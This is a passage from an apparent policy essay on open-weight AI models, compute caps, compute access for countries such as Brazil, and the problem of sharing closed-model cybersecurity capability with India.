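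Free weights help a country much less if it lacks the hardware to run them. Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District government, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. Smaller models can run on ordinary servers, and the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But Gomes stresses that running someone else's model cheaply does not teach a country to train one. Chips, electricity and training for engineers would help a government in that position more than guaranteed access to Claude or GPT.

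Under a low compute cap, developers could not train larger successors to today's models, so the few months' lag of open-weight models would become a lasting difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the index described earlier unless better training methods or a new release closed the gap. The leading developers could close it by publishing the weights of their best permitted models, but they could not recall the weights afterward.

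If the compute cap were high, open-weight developers would have room to catch up, but they might then stop releasing their models. A company that trails the leader can win users by giving its model away. Once both have reached the cap, it may prefer to charge. A treaty that relied on free models would therefore need someone to commit to keep releasing them, and that promise could be unreliable too.

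The remaining advantage of closed models may matter most in cybersecurity, where open-weight models are further behind than they are overall. India wanted Claude Mythos 5 to find flaws in its critical software, and the same skill would help an attacker. In such cases, a supplier could scan the software and share a list of the flaws instead of the model. Less of the capability would leak, but India would have to show a foreign company the code that runs its banks and power grid.
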